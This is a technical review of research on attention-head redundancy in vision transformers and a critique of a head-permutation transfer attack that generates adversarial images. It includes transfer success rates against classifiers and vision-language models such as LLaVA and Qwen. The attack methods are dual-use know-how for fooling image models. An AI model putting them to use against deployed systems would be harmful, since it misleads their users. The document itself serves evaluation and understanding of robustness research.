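Attention was less uniform in the network trained with all the penalties than in the ordinary network, and the weights within each map varied more, although no penalty directly targeted this. Some of the similarity in the ordinary network may therefore come from diffuse attention rather than a shared preference for certain patches. The experiment can't show how much, because the training also changed the patch tokens and the network's weights.

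### Matching heads across layers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of similarity between layers. They trained a ViT-Base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, first on 300 million images and then on ImageNet at a resolution of 384 by 384, which gives 576 patches instead of 196. On 10,000 ImageNet images, they scored the similarity between heads as one minus total variation and kept the score of the best-matching pair of heads for every pair of layers.

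Adjacent layers were the most alike, and the vision transformer had more similar layers than the two language models tested in the same way. Each head was also compared with its closest match in the previous layer, so that the result would not depend on one lucky pair. In the larger language model, which has 16 heads per layer, the best-matched head had a similarity of about 0.8, the fifth-worst about 0.6, and the worst below 0.5. The equivalent figures for the vision transformer appear only in a graph. Some heads thus repeat much of what the previous layer did, and others do something new.

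Is this repetition something that training produces, or would any transformer have it? Bhojanapalli and colleagues approach the question with a short proof about two heads whose query and key matrices contain independent random numbers with an average of zero. Both heads receive the same tokens. Writing Ã₁ and Ã₂ for their scores before softmax, the expected squared difference for any query i and key j is

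$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{A}_1-\tilde{A}_2)_{ij}^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{A}_1)_{ij}^2\big]$$

Expanding the square on the left gives the sum of the two squared scores minus twice their product. The product averages to zero because the heads are independent, and the squared scores have the same average because both heads draw their weights from the same distribution. The average squared difference is therefore twice the average squared score, so the scores of two random heads typically differ by √2, or about 1.4, times the size of a typical score.

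The size of the scores determines whether the maps differ too. If a typical score is 3, the heads' scores differ by about 4.2, which changes a weight by a factor of about 70 before softmax rescales the row. If a typical score is 0.1, they differ by about 0.14 and the factor is only 1.15, so even random heads would have similar maps.

Their experiment on this question avoids the difficulty by measuring real maps. They trained one six-layer network on Wikipedia text and another on random data, then compared the layers of each on both kinds of input. The network trained on Wikipedia had more similar layers on both, so training on structured data seems to have produced the similarity. Both networks were language models, though. A vision transformer might behave the same way, but images are structured differently from text, so the result doesn't necessarily apply.

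### Copying maps from earlier layers

If neighbouring layers compute nearly the same attention maps, a network should be able to compute a map once and use it in several layers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this by training vision transformers with heads that copy a map from an earlier layer instead of computing their own.

| Network | Maps calculated per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
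| Standard, 12 layers | 144 | 84.51 ± 0.13 |
| 6 of 12 heads reuse maps in 10 layers | 84 | 84.29 ± 0.06 |
| All 12 heads reuse maps in 6 layers | 72 | 83.55 ± 0.18 |
| 13 layers, 6 heads reuse maps in 10 layers | 96 | 84.69 ± 0.24 |

In the second row, half the heads in each of layers 2 to 11 take their maps from the layer just before, and accuracy falls by only 0.22 points. The third row is a more drastic test. Layers 2 to 7 all use the maps of layer 1, so seven layers share 12 attention maps, and accuracy still falls by less than one point. Using the saved parameters for a thirteenth layer brings the network level with the standard one.

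These results are limited evidence about ordinary vision transformers because the researchers built the sharing in before training, so the network could learn maps that suit several layers at once. An ordinary network might have reached the same accuracy with quite different maps in each layer. Testing whether its maps are interchangeable would require swapping them after training.

A language model also did almost as well with no attention maps in half its layers, so a network's accuracy with reused maps isn't strong evidence that the original maps were alike. Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed attention from 12 layers of a 24-layer network instead of reusing maps. On a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the standard network scored 87.97, the one with reused maps 87.75 and the one without attention in those layers 87.3.

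They also give a theoretical reason why reuse should work when maps are similar. In a simplified network with two layers and one head in each, if the two maps differ by at most ε, a network with a shared map can come within 2ε + ε²/2 of the original output. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.205 when the inputs and weights have a size of at most 1. The simplified network leaves out the feed-forward network's nonlinear step. The proof also treats the map obtained from averaged scores as the average of the two maps, which is only approximately true because of softmax. The result helps explain why small differences between maps should have small effects, but it doesn't guarantee this for a real vision transformer.

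### Very deep networks

Repetition between layers may become more of a problem as networks get deeper. *DeepViT* (Zhou et al., 2021) called the growing similarity of attention maps in deeper layers "attention collapse". *MaiT* (Li, Shafiee Ardestani and Hassoun, 2022) adapted a similarity measure from *DeepViT* and applied it to a 36-layer version of DeiT-Tiny. The average cosine similarity between layers was 0.75 over the last eight layers.

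They compare heads with the same number, such as head 1 in layer 30 with head 1 in layer 31, which is much like pairing heads at random. An average of 0.75 is therefore more striking than it would be if each head were paired with its closest match. It suggests that most heads in these layers resemble most others, including those in their own layer. This would fit Yun and Ro's average of 78.3 percent within the late layers of the 12-layer DeiT-Tiny.

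Going from 24 to 36 layers also helped little, raising the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny by only 0.25 points, to 78.6 percent. Li and colleagues tried to make the layers differ by giving some heads a mask that favours each patch's immediate neighbours. When they masked one head in every layer, the average similarity of the unmasked heads stayed at 0.75 over the last eight layers. When they masked all three heads in the early layers but only one in the later layers, the average fell to 0.65 and accuracy rose to 79.8 percent.

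The higher accuracy could come from the greater variety of maps or from attention to neighbouring patches, which is useful in images whatever the other heads do. A further test supports the second explanation. Li and colleagues gave one head in each layer of a 24-layer network a random mask that blocked as many connections as the local one. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points compared with the unmasked network, so making a head different from the others is evidently not enough to improve accuracy.

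In *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the attention block, with all six of its heads, from one layer of DeiT-Small at a time. For most layers, accuracy fell by less than 5 percent, even without further training. Removing one of the simple nonlinear functions in the feed-forward networks usually left accuracy at 0.1 percent, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. So, at least before retraining, removing an attention block does much less harm than removing some other parts of the network.

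Su and colleagues warn that a network that can spare one attention block can't necessarily spare many. Each further removal reduces the network's ability to exchange information between patches, and accuracy drops sharply when they remove a large share of the blocks. Losing one block may do little harm because neighbouring layers attend to the same patches, or because every block only adds to the vectors it receives, so the old vectors pass on unchanged when the block is gone. We can't distinguish between these explanations by measuring accuracy after removing blocks, or by disabling heads as Liu and colleagues do.

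### Comparing the measurements

| Study | Network | Heads compared | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and Ro | DeiT-Tiny, 3 heads | All pairs within a layer | Cosine | 0.18 to 0.92, depending on the layer |
| Yun and Ro | DeiT-Tiny, 6 heads | All pairs within a layer | Cosine | 0.34 to 0.81, depending on the layer |
| Xu and colleagues | DeiT-Small | All pairs within a layer | Cosine | 0.50 on average over all layers |
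| Xu and colleagues | PVTv2-b1 | All pairs within a layer | Cosine | 0.73 on average over all layers |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 families | Heads within a layer | Cosine | Lower in Swin, Refiner and SAM-ViT |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ViT-Base | Best match in another layer | One minus total variation | Highest for adjacent layers |
| Li and colleagues | DeiT-Tiny, 36 layers | Same-numbered heads in different layers | Cosine | 0.75 on average over the last 8 layers |

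The best-supported finding is that heads become more alike towards the end of the network. This appears within layers in both of Yun and Ro's networks and between layers in Li and colleagues' much deeper one. In Chen and colleagues' pictures of a 24-layer DeiT, the penalties on similarity also changed the later layers most, as one would expect if the heads there had been the most alike.

The numbers are often not comparable. Suppose one head attends evenly to the whole image and another attends evenly to its left half. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, but one minus total variation gives 0.50. Networks could therefore rank differently under the two measures. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' best matches also cannot be compared with averages over all pairs.

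The number of images is probably a smaller problem. In a language model, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found nearly the same averages with 10,000 examples as with a million. Yun and Ro used only 128 images, as did Xu and colleagues. That should be enough for a rough average, but small differences between layers are less certain.

If Yun and Ro averaged over all 197 rows, the 91.2 percent similarity they report for layer 12 comes almost entirely from patch rows, which have no influence on the label in that layer. None of these studies reports how similar the heads are in an untrained vision transformer for comparison.

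Network size also limits how far these findings apply to the attack. Liu and colleagues computed their perturbations on ViT-B/16, which has 12 heads per layer, while the exact within-layer figures come from smaller networks. Xu and colleagues expect larger networks to be more redundant, but they didn't measure any. In Yun and Ro's experiment, going from three heads to six made the late layers less uniform, so 12 heads may not agree as closely as three. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured a ViT-Base with the same number of layers and heads as Liu and colleagues' surrogate, but their result concerns the best matches between layers. Some heads in ViT-B/16 therefore probably repeat the maps of earlier ones, but we can't tell from this result how many heads in the same layer share a region.

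## Do similar heads look at the object?

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) shows the CLS attention maps of all six heads in the last layer of DeiT-S, for an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. The second was trained to label images correctly after adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value. In the ordinary network, the six maps are mostly sparse and similar. In the adversarially trained network, attention concentrates on the object, and the heads attend to different parts of it or to different objects in the picture.

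They found the same contrast in the eight last-layer heads of XCiT-S, a transformer that adds convolutions and mostly computes attention between features instead of between patches. They also mapped the length of each patch's key vector, which tends to be greater in salient areas. In the ordinary XCiT-S, the maps show meaningful features but also strongly activated patches at random positions. The robust version has no such patches, and its heads highlight complementary details.

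Croce and Hein show example images but don't measure how similar the heads are or what share of their attention falls on the object. They do measure accuracy on 1,000 images. The robust DeiT-S labels 66.4 percent correctly without an attack and 35.6 percent under attack, and the corresponding figures for the robust XCiT-S are 72.8 and 41.7 percent. The ordinary and robust networks also came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have affected the attention maps.

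Another of their experiments tested more directly where attacks work. They let an attacker fill one 16 by 16 square with any content, tried every position in the image, and recorded how much the loss rose. In the robust networks, the loss was highest where the square covered features of the labelled class. This was true even of the robust ResNet-50, which has no attention heads, so the pattern doesn't depend on them. The ordinary networks did not show this pattern, although the attack fooled the ordinary DeiT-S on every image. A visible square is very different from a faint perturbation of the whole image, but the result is a reason not to assume that an ordinary network is most vulnerable where the object is.

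A single number could show whether two heads share the object. One minus total variation adds up the smaller of the two heads' weights for each token, so it splits into a part on the object's patches, O, and a part elsewhere:

$$1-\text{TV} = \sum_{j \in O}\min(A_{h,j},\,A_{h',j}) \;+\; \sum_{j \notin O}\min(A_{h,j},\,A_{h',j})$$

Heads A and B from the earlier example have the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If the object fills patch 1, they share 0.6 of their attention on the object and 0.3 elsewhere, but if it fills patch 4, they share only 0.1 on the object and 0.8 elsewhere. Most research has studied object coverage and agreement between heads separately, so evidence on the two has to be combined from different studies.

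### The same network trained in six ways

Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared ViT-B/16 networks trained in different ways. They averaged each head's CLS attention map over 5,000 ImageNet images and also looked at individual images.

| Network | Training task | CLS maps in the middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | Predict ImageNet labels | A few scattered patches, repeated across heads and layers |
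| CLIP | Match images with captions | A few scattered patches, repeated across heads and layers |
| DINO | Match a teacher network's output for another view of the image | Centred blobs, from heads that follow the foreground object |
| MoCo v3 | Tell views of the same image from views of others | Centred blobs, from heads that follow the foreground object |
| MAE | Fill in the pixels of hidden patches | More varied |
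| BEiT | Predict codes for hidden patches | More varied |

The blobs are in the centre because photographers tend to put the object there. The scattered patterns of the supervised and CLIP networks are harder to explain. Many heads in many layers attend strongly to the same small group of patches, at seemingly arbitrary positions that differ from image to image. Croce and Hein's sparse, similar maps fit this description. The supervised network is the closest to the surrogate that Liu and colleagues attacked.

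Walmer and colleagues also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects in 5,294 images. For each head, they kept the most-attended patches that together held 60 percent of the attention. They computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by those patches and the object, divided by the total area they cover. They graph the IoU of the best head in each layer.

In all six networks, the score levels off around layers 3 to 6. The supervised and CLIP networks' scores stay fairly close to the others' until about the middle layers, then drop as the scattered patterns appear. A second set of 5,000 images gave very similar results.

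A high score for the best head shows that at least one of the 12 heads follows the object, but the others may not. In the late supervised layers, even the best head scores low, so all 12 heads score low.

But IoU penalises heads for concentrating their attention, even when it falls on the object. Suppose the object fills 60 of the 196 patches. If 60 percent of one head's attention covers 50 patches, 40 of them on the object, its IoU is 40 / (60 + 50 − 40) = 0.57. If 60 percent of another head's attention covers three patches, all on the object, its IoU is 3 / 60 = 0.05. Some of the drop in the supervised network could therefore come from sparser attention. The arbitrary-looking positions in the individual maps suggest that much of the drop comes from heads attending less to the object. The share of attention inside the object's outline would be a better test.

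Larger patches seem to make attention less scattered. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, which form a 7-by-7 grid, the supervised and CLIP networks also attend to regions around the object in their last layer. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the scattered patterns may be a sign of overfitting, since they are weaker in networks with fewer tokens.

The late layers are still useful. When Walmer and colleagues classified images by comparing CLS vectors, the supervised network did best with its last layer, at 83.8 percent. They suggest that the network finishes analysing the scene in earlier layers and uses the late ones to reach a decision.

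### When attention becomes homogeneous

DINO is the usual example of a model whose heads learn to find objects without labels. Croce and Hein compare the robust DeiT-S to DINO because the heads in both models separate parts of the scene. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, seem to contradict this. They report that attention maps become nearly identical in the later layers of networks trained by contrastive learning, including DINO and MoCo.

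The main comparison is between two ViT-B/16 networks, one trained with MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM, which reconstructs hidden patches. In MoCo's later layers, two query patches from different parts of the image produce almost the same attention map, which has the shape of the object. In SimMIM, each query patch attends mainly to nearby patches and similar ones.

Park and colleagues measure this with normalised mutual information. They give each of the N query tokens a probability of 1/N and treat the attention weights as the probability of each key k given the query q:

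$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here I is the information that the query gives about where the attention goes, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 1 if every token attends only to itself and 0 if every query has the same attention map. In the later layers, MoCo scores much lower than SimMIM. DINO also scores low there, like MoCo, while MAE and BEiT score higher, like SimMIM.

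This score compares the queries within one head, so it can't show whether two heads attend to the same patches. Suppose every query in one head divides its attention evenly between patches 1 and 2, and every query in another head divides it evenly between patches 3 and 4. Both heads score 0, but they have no patches in common. DINO's heads can therefore each have one map for all queries and still attend to different parts of the object.

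Park and colleagues have other evidence that MoCo's heads agree. They say that the collapse occurs across heads as well as queries, and they find that the representations of different heads are more similar (by cosine similarity) in MoCo than in SimMIM, again in the later layers. That comparison appears to concern the heads' outputs, not where they attend. Park and colleagues also report that going from ViT-Small to ViT-Base made SimMIM's heads more diverse but hardly changed MoCo's, and conclude that extra heads are largely wasted in MoCo. This test may be weaker than it seems, because Walmer and colleagues note that the official MoCo version of ViT-Small already has 12 heads per layer, as many as ViT-Base. If Park and colleagues used that version, the number of heads did not change.

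The training task may explain this difference. Contrastive learning compares whole images, which rewards summarizing the main object, while reconstruction needs separate information about every patch. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar difference mathematically, in which contrastive learning collapses to global attention patterns and MAE learns diverse ones.

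Training on labels also seems to make attention maps more alike. When Park and colleagues trained SimMIM further on a labelled task, the mutual information in its later layers fell sharply. So attention in late layers may depend little on the query in both supervised and contrastive networks. In MoCo the shared map outlines the object, whereas in Walmer and colleagues' supervised network it consists of scattered patches. Even in MoCo, a few heads in the third layer are exceptions, with mutual information close to 1.

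### What the scattered patches are

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced many of these patches to a small group of tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as normal (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). In a 40-layer version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, they classed patch tokens with a length above 150 as outliers. These made up 2.37 percent of patch tokens, or about six per image at a resolution of 224 by 224. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) also puts the share in DINOv2 at about 2 percent.

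The outliers appear around layer 15, and only after about a third of training. They tend to replace patches that closely resemble their neighbours, typically in uniform background, and are more common near the image border than in the centre. The CLS token attends strongly to them, which makes them attention sinks.

Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in Base-size networks from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DeiT-III, a later supervised recipe. They found none in the original DINO. This matches Walmer and colleagues' division between networks with scattered patterns and networks that follow the object. The two teams probably saw the same phenomenon, although they tested different supervised networks.

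Whether a model has outliers depends less on its size than Darcet and colleagues first thought. Within DINOv2, they saw outliers only in the three largest versions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found outliers in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP networks with fewer than 300 million parameters. They define outliers as the 2 percent of tokens with the longest vectors, so their study can't confirm how common outliers are. It does show that long vectors and strong attention are separate properties, because some patches in DINOv2 Large dominate the attention map without having unusually long vectors. In Swin, the outliers form clusters that follow the content of the image, so background sinks are not universal.

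Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are strongly active at the outlier positions. The strong CLS attention appears after the outliers do. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers to randomly chosen patches by changing where such neurons are active, and the attention moved with them. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

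They then moved the outliers out of the image and into an extra token that started as a vector of zeros, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 percent. Strong attention to a patch is therefore poor evidence that the network needs what the patch depicts. When they switched the neurons off instead, accuracy fell by about 20 percent, so the network does need the outliers.

### How sinks make heads look alike

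In the earlier five-token example, a shared token with 0.6 of the attention made two different heads look alike. In a full-sized map, half that share is enough. Suppose two heads each put 0.3 of their attention on the same background patch. One spreads the other 0.7 evenly over 97 patches, and the second spreads its 0.7 over 97 different patches. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.7^2/97} = 0.95$$

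although 70 percent of their attention doesn't overlap at all. One minus total variation gives 0.30. If the object lies among the other patches, the heads share none of their attention on it.

Yun and Ro's similarity of more than 91 percent in the last two layers of DeiT-Tiny could partly come from this effect.

But sinks don't make all heads alike. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, mapped them head by head in the Large version of DINOv2. Some heads had a sink on nearly 80 percent of images, while heads next to them never did. Such a layer would contain some similar heads and some quite different ones, so its average similarity could be moderate. They also found that in two versions of DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP, the CLS token receives the most attention in the early layers and patches receive the most in later ones. A shared sink in an early layer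 may therefore be the CLS token rather than part of the image.

### Can a background patch carry the object?

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks as uninformative tokens, and those in vision transformers as low-information background patches. This description fits the patches' pixels but not always their tokens, which may have collected information from the rest of the image by the time the heads attend to them.

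Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one token per image. The classifiers identified the aircraft model in a photograph 17.1 percent of the time from a normal patch token and 79.1 percent of the time from an outlier. Outliers contained less information about their own position, which could be predicted with 22.8 percent accuracy, compared with 41.7 percent for normal tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that outliers were better for classifying images. In a medium-sized DeiT-III, accuracy on ImageNet was 79.0 percent using outliers and 69.2 percent using normal tokens.

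Whether a head uses this information depends on the value vector. Fesser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sink. The first kind has a value vector near zero, so a head with nothing to add, which still has to attend somewhere, can attend to it with little effect. In the largest DINOv2, these sinks occur mostly in the early and middle layers, and their value vectors are less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, many sinks are of the second kind, with value vectors of normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. When Fesser and colleagues set the sinks' value vectors to zero, the final patch tokens hardly changed for the first kind but did change for the second.

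Heads that share a sink with a near-zero value get almost nothing from it that a perturbation could corrupt. Heads that share a sink of the second kind may all depend on a summary of the image, which could include the object. The attack's gradient would then run from the background token back through earlier layers to the pixels that supplied the summary. So the heads could share evidence about the object without attending to the patches that show it.

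Changing only the pixels under an outlier is unlikely to have much effect. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend CLIP against misleading words written into an image. They moved the outliers onto the words, which hid the words from the network and improved its robustness by 43 percent.

### Which networks and layers fit the claim

The later layers of contrastive networks best fit the claim that heads attend to similar regions. In those layers, MoCo's heads attend to the object, and Park and colleagues report that they agree with each other. DINO's heads also attend to the object, but each may attend to a different part of it. That would be enough for an attack on the whole object, but it would not support the claim that the heads attend to similar regions. Robust classifiers resemble DINO, although the evidence comes from example images, and some heads in a robust version of CLIP attend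 to blank regions.

In the supervised ViT-B/16, the usual surrogate, the layers where heads agree most seem to differ from the layers where they cover the object best. Some heads attend closely to the object from about layer 3 to the middle of the network, but heads in those layers were not very similar in the smaller networks that Yun and Ro measured. Heads become most alike near the end, where the supervised network's attention is mostly on scattered patches. "Shared salient region" is therefore not a good description of its late attention maps. It could still describe the information that reaches the heads, but attention maps alone can't show that.

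## What does permuting the heads during an attack show?

When Liu and colleagues shuffled attention maps among the surrogate's heads, the resulting perturbations generally fooled other models more often. They take this as support for the claim that the heads attend to the same regions. But shuffling identical maps would change nothing, so the improvement must come from some difference between the heads. Random changes to parts of a network that contain no heads also improve transfer, which suggests the simpler explanation that randomness itself helps.

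The claim builds on an older observation that perturbations computed on vision transformers tend to transfer better than those computed on convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues link this to redundant computation in vision transformers. They use the redundancy to strengthen an attack, whereas other researchers use it to make networks smaller or faster.

### How the permutation works

An ordinary layer combines each head's attention map with the same head's value vectors. Permutation breaks up these pairs, so that head 3 might use its own values with the map of head 7. With π for a random reordering of the 12 heads, the layer's output becomes

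$$\text{MultiHead}_{\pi} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_{\pi(h)} \, Z \, W_V^h W_O^h$$

Permuting the heads swaps attention maps between them, while each head keeps its own value and output matrices. Liu and colleagues reorder the scores before softmax, which gives the same result because softmax is applied to each head separately.

For example, in the earlier image with four patches, head A attends mostly to patch 1 and head C mostly to patch 4. Suppose A passes on information about colour and C about texture. After a swap, the layer gets most of its colour information from patch 4 and most of its texture information from patch 1.

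The attack draws a new permutation in each of its ten rounds and uses the shuffled network only to compute the gradient. The victim models classify the finished image with their own heads in the normal order.

In each round, the attack selects each layer with probability p and shuffles a share r of the heads in each selected layer. With p = 0.5 and r = 1.0, it shuffles all 12 heads in about six of the 12 layers. A random shuffle leaves one item in place on average, however many items there are, so about 11 heads in each of those layers receive another head's map. In a typical round, that is 66 of the model's 144 heads. With r = 0.5, five of the six shuffled heads in each selected layer would receive a different map, or 30 heads in all.

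### The effect on transfer

Liu and colleagues added the permutation to MI-FGSM. They used the same surrogate (ViT-B/16), images and settings as before. The seven victim models are three other transformers (PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T) and four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3).

Larger values of p and r generally made the perturbations more transferable, but too much shuffling lowered the success rate, for example at p = 0.5 and r = 1.0. Liu and colleagues present these results in a graph and give no success rates in the text. The text also doesn't make clear whether the attack then did worse than ordinary MI-FGSM or only worse than it did with milder shuffling.

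A related experiment randomly dropped individual attention weights instead of moving whole maps. Attacks on the surrogate stayed about as successful until the share of dropped weights reached 0.4, then became less successful. Against the other models, success rose and then fell as more weights were dropped, and the peak came at a different share for each model. An attacker who can't query the victim model therefore wouldn't know the best share in advance.

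Liu and colleagues conclude that moderate dropping focuses the perturbation on fewer, more transferable features. But their formula doesn't fully remove the dropped weights, because it multiplies some of the scores by zero before softmax, and a score of zero still produces a positive weight. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token had a weight of 0.67. If its score is multiplied by zero, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. A token with a negative score would gain attention. If the code follows the formula, the operation randomly distorts the attention maps more than it makes them sparse.

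### What the network tolerates

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues measured how well a ViT classifies ordinary images when they disabled parts of it. Accuracy remained high when they randomly switched off 30 to 50 percent of the heads in every layer, or the same share of neurons in the feed-forward networks. It was also stable when they removed up to half of the patch tokens or zeroed up to half of the attention weights.

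This is a harder test than the one by Yun and Ro, who switched off heads in one layer at a time and kept the best result. Disabling half the heads in a 144-head model removes 72 at once. The result is good evidence that the heads are functionally redundant, but it doesn't show that the remaining heads attend to the same regions as the disabled ones. The same test gave a similar result for feed-forward neurons, which have no attention maps.

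Disabling a head also differs from giving it another head's map, because a disabled head contributes nothing, while a head with the wrong map contributes information from places it would not normally draw on. At p = 0.5 and r = 1.0, about 46 percent of heads have the wrong map in a typical round. The network tolerates having that share of its heads disabled, yet transfer had already declined at this setting. Either wrong maps do more damage than missing heads, or transfer suffers before accuracy does. The shuffled network's clean accuracy would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

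### The combined attack

Liu and colleagues put the most emphasis on an average success rate of 86.9 percent with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, compared with 54.1 percent for MI-FGSM. Permuting the heads is only one of five operations used to reach this figure.

| Operation | Change to the surrogate | Reported effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention dropping | Random attention scores multiplied by zero | Rises, then falls |
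| Head permutation | Maps shuffled among heads | Generally rises with p and r, falls when shuffling is excessive |
| Clean tokens | Tokens from the unperturbed image added in every layer | Rises for most victims, best at moderate amounts |
| Ghost experts | Up to five copies of each feed-forward network, each with random neurons switched off, averaged together | Rises with the number of copies, best with 30 percent of neurons off |
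| Robust tokens | Extra tokens trained to make the surrogate resist attacks | Average success rises from 54.1 to as much as 69.8 percent |

For each layer, the attack keeps a probability for each available operation, draws some operations in each round and adjusts the probabilities to increase the loss. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it chose permutation, and they don't test the combined attack without it, so permutation's contribution to the 86.9 percent is unknown.

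Robust tokens are the only operation for which the paper gives exact figures. With 400 tokens, about twice as many as the image has patches, average success reaches 68.3 percent when the tokens are trained separately for each image and 69.8 percent when they are trained once for all images. The gain over MI-FGSM is nearly half that of the combined attack, although gains from several operations needn't add up. With only 10 tokens trained once for all images, success drops to 21.9 percent, less than half the rate of the unmodified attack.

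The published averages are hard to compare because some include the success rate on the surrogate itself and others don't. When ViT-B/16 is the surrogate, all the averages include this rate, which is close to 100 percent for most attacks. When PiT-B is the surrogate, most averages leave it out, but those of TGR, GNS and FPR, three attacks designed for vision transformers, include it. When Swin-T is the surrogate, only the new attack's average leaves it out, which understates that attack's lead. Averages over the seven victims alone are easier to compare.

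| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PGN | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.9 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
| PiT-B | 44.6 | 75.1 | 87.4 |
| Swin-T | 34.4 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

PGN ranks second for all three surrogates. With ViT-B/16, the published averages are 77.8 percent for PGN and 86.9 percent for the combined attack. PGN searches for perturbations around which the loss stays high in every direction, and it doesn't modify attention heads. It accounts for 27 of the 37 points by which the combined attack beats MI-FGSM on ViT-B/16, so a large improvement in transfer evidently doesn't require changing the heads. PGN also beats TGR, GNS and FPR, which average between 57.7 and 64.2 percent on the same seven victims.

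Liu and colleagues also tested LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek, four models that answer questions about images, with images perturbed on ViT-B/16. Each model had to choose a label from 1,000 candidates. The combined attack beat PGN by 2.2 points on average. It led the next best attack by 5.5 points on Qwen and 2.6 on InternVL, so it had almost no advantage on average on the other two.

### A second team's scores

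The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes the combined attack under the name LL2S. With a ViT as the surrogate, the attack averages 85.0 percent over the same seven victims, matching the original paper, although the benchmark uses a different set of 1,000 images. The attack's performance therefore doesn't seem to depend on a favorable choice of images.

| Attack | Average over seven victims | Adversarially trained network | Published average, 13 models and defences |
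|---|---|---|---|
| LL2S | 85.0 | 44.5 | 75.6 |
| ATT | 72.2 | 45.2 | 63.9 |
| FPR | 69.3 | 46.4 | 62.1 |
| TGR | 68.8 | 45.4 | 61.7 |

The published average includes the surrogate and five defences. Against the defences alone, LL2S averages 57.7 percent. It does much better than the other three attacks against defences that are designed to remove the perturbation before classification, but it has no advantage against the adversarially trained network. This matters for the shared-region explanation because Croce and Hein found that adversarially trained networks rely on features of the labelled object. If LL2S were especially good at damaging those features, it might do better than the other attacks against the adversarially trained network.

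However, the comparison is only weak evidence against the explanation. An adversarially trained network learns to withstand this kind of perturbation, and attacks on it all get similar scores. Even plain I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate reached 39.7 percent in the same benchmark, so the network may make many of the errors without any attack.

Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's lead author, has written earlier papers on transfer attacks with Zeliang Zhang, who led Liu and colleagues' project. The benchmark also tests only the combined attack. It doesn't measure head permutation separately or examine why it works, and no published reply to Liu and colleagues seems to do so either.

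### What if the heads were identical?

Shuffling the attention maps among a layer's 12 heads improved transfer in some cases and reduced it in others, so the heads differ in ways that matter to the attack. If all the heads had the same map on any given image, shuffling would leave the layer's output and gradient unchanged. The attack would then produce the same perturbation, and transfer would not change.

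This argument holds only if the heads' maps match on slightly changed versions of the image as well as on the original. The gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the pixels, and part of that response comes through the attention maps, because queries and keys depend on the image. Two heads could have identical maps for one photograph that change differently when a pixel changes. Swapping those maps would not change the prediction for that photograph but would change the gradient. So the gain requires heads that differ either in their maps or in how their maps respond to changes in the image.

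The more similar two heads' attention maps are, the less swapping them can change a head's output. If the total variation distance between two rows is TV and the longest value vector has length v, swapping the rows changes the head's output for that query by at most 2 × TV × v. This limit is 0.2v for heads A and B, whose distance is 0.1, and 1.2v for A and C, whose distance is 0.6. The bound covers only the head's output, not other effects of permutation.

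Complete shuffling, at p = 0.5 and r = 1.0, reduced transfer, which suggests that at least some heads need their own maps, or something close to them. If the maps were interchangeable, complete shuffling would be as harmless as partial shuffling.

If the attack still fools the original surrogate after permutation, that would mean the shuffled network is similar enough to the original for its gradient to be useful. It wouldn't support the stronger claim. The residual connections, which carry each token's old vector past the attention block, could explain much of this similarity, and so could the feed-forward networks, which permutation doesn't change. Liu and colleagues' comment about a consistently high success rate on the surrogate refers to the dropping experiment, not the permutation experiment.

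In the appendix, they cite three papers to support the claim that heads are similar to some degree, but they don't measure the similarity. Two of the titles refer to techniques for language models. One technique converts multi-head attention into a more efficient form in which heads share keys and values, and the other compresses the keys and values that a model stores while it generates text. The third title, *What Matters in Transformers? Not All Attention Is Needed*, doesn't specify a type of model and is about whether attention is necessary, not whether heads attend to the same things. Measurements from vision transformers would be more relevant.

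### The best case for shared information

Liu and colleagues don't need identical heads, though. Their argument is more convincing if the heads have partly similar maps, with a large common component and smaller individual differences. We can write each map as the layer's average map plus a remainder that is specific to the head:

$$A_h = \bar{A} + D_h, \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h$$

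The permuted output then splits into two parts:

$$\text{MultiHead}_{\pi} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \bar{A}\, Z\, W_V^h W_O^h \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{12} D_{\pi(h)}\, Z\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

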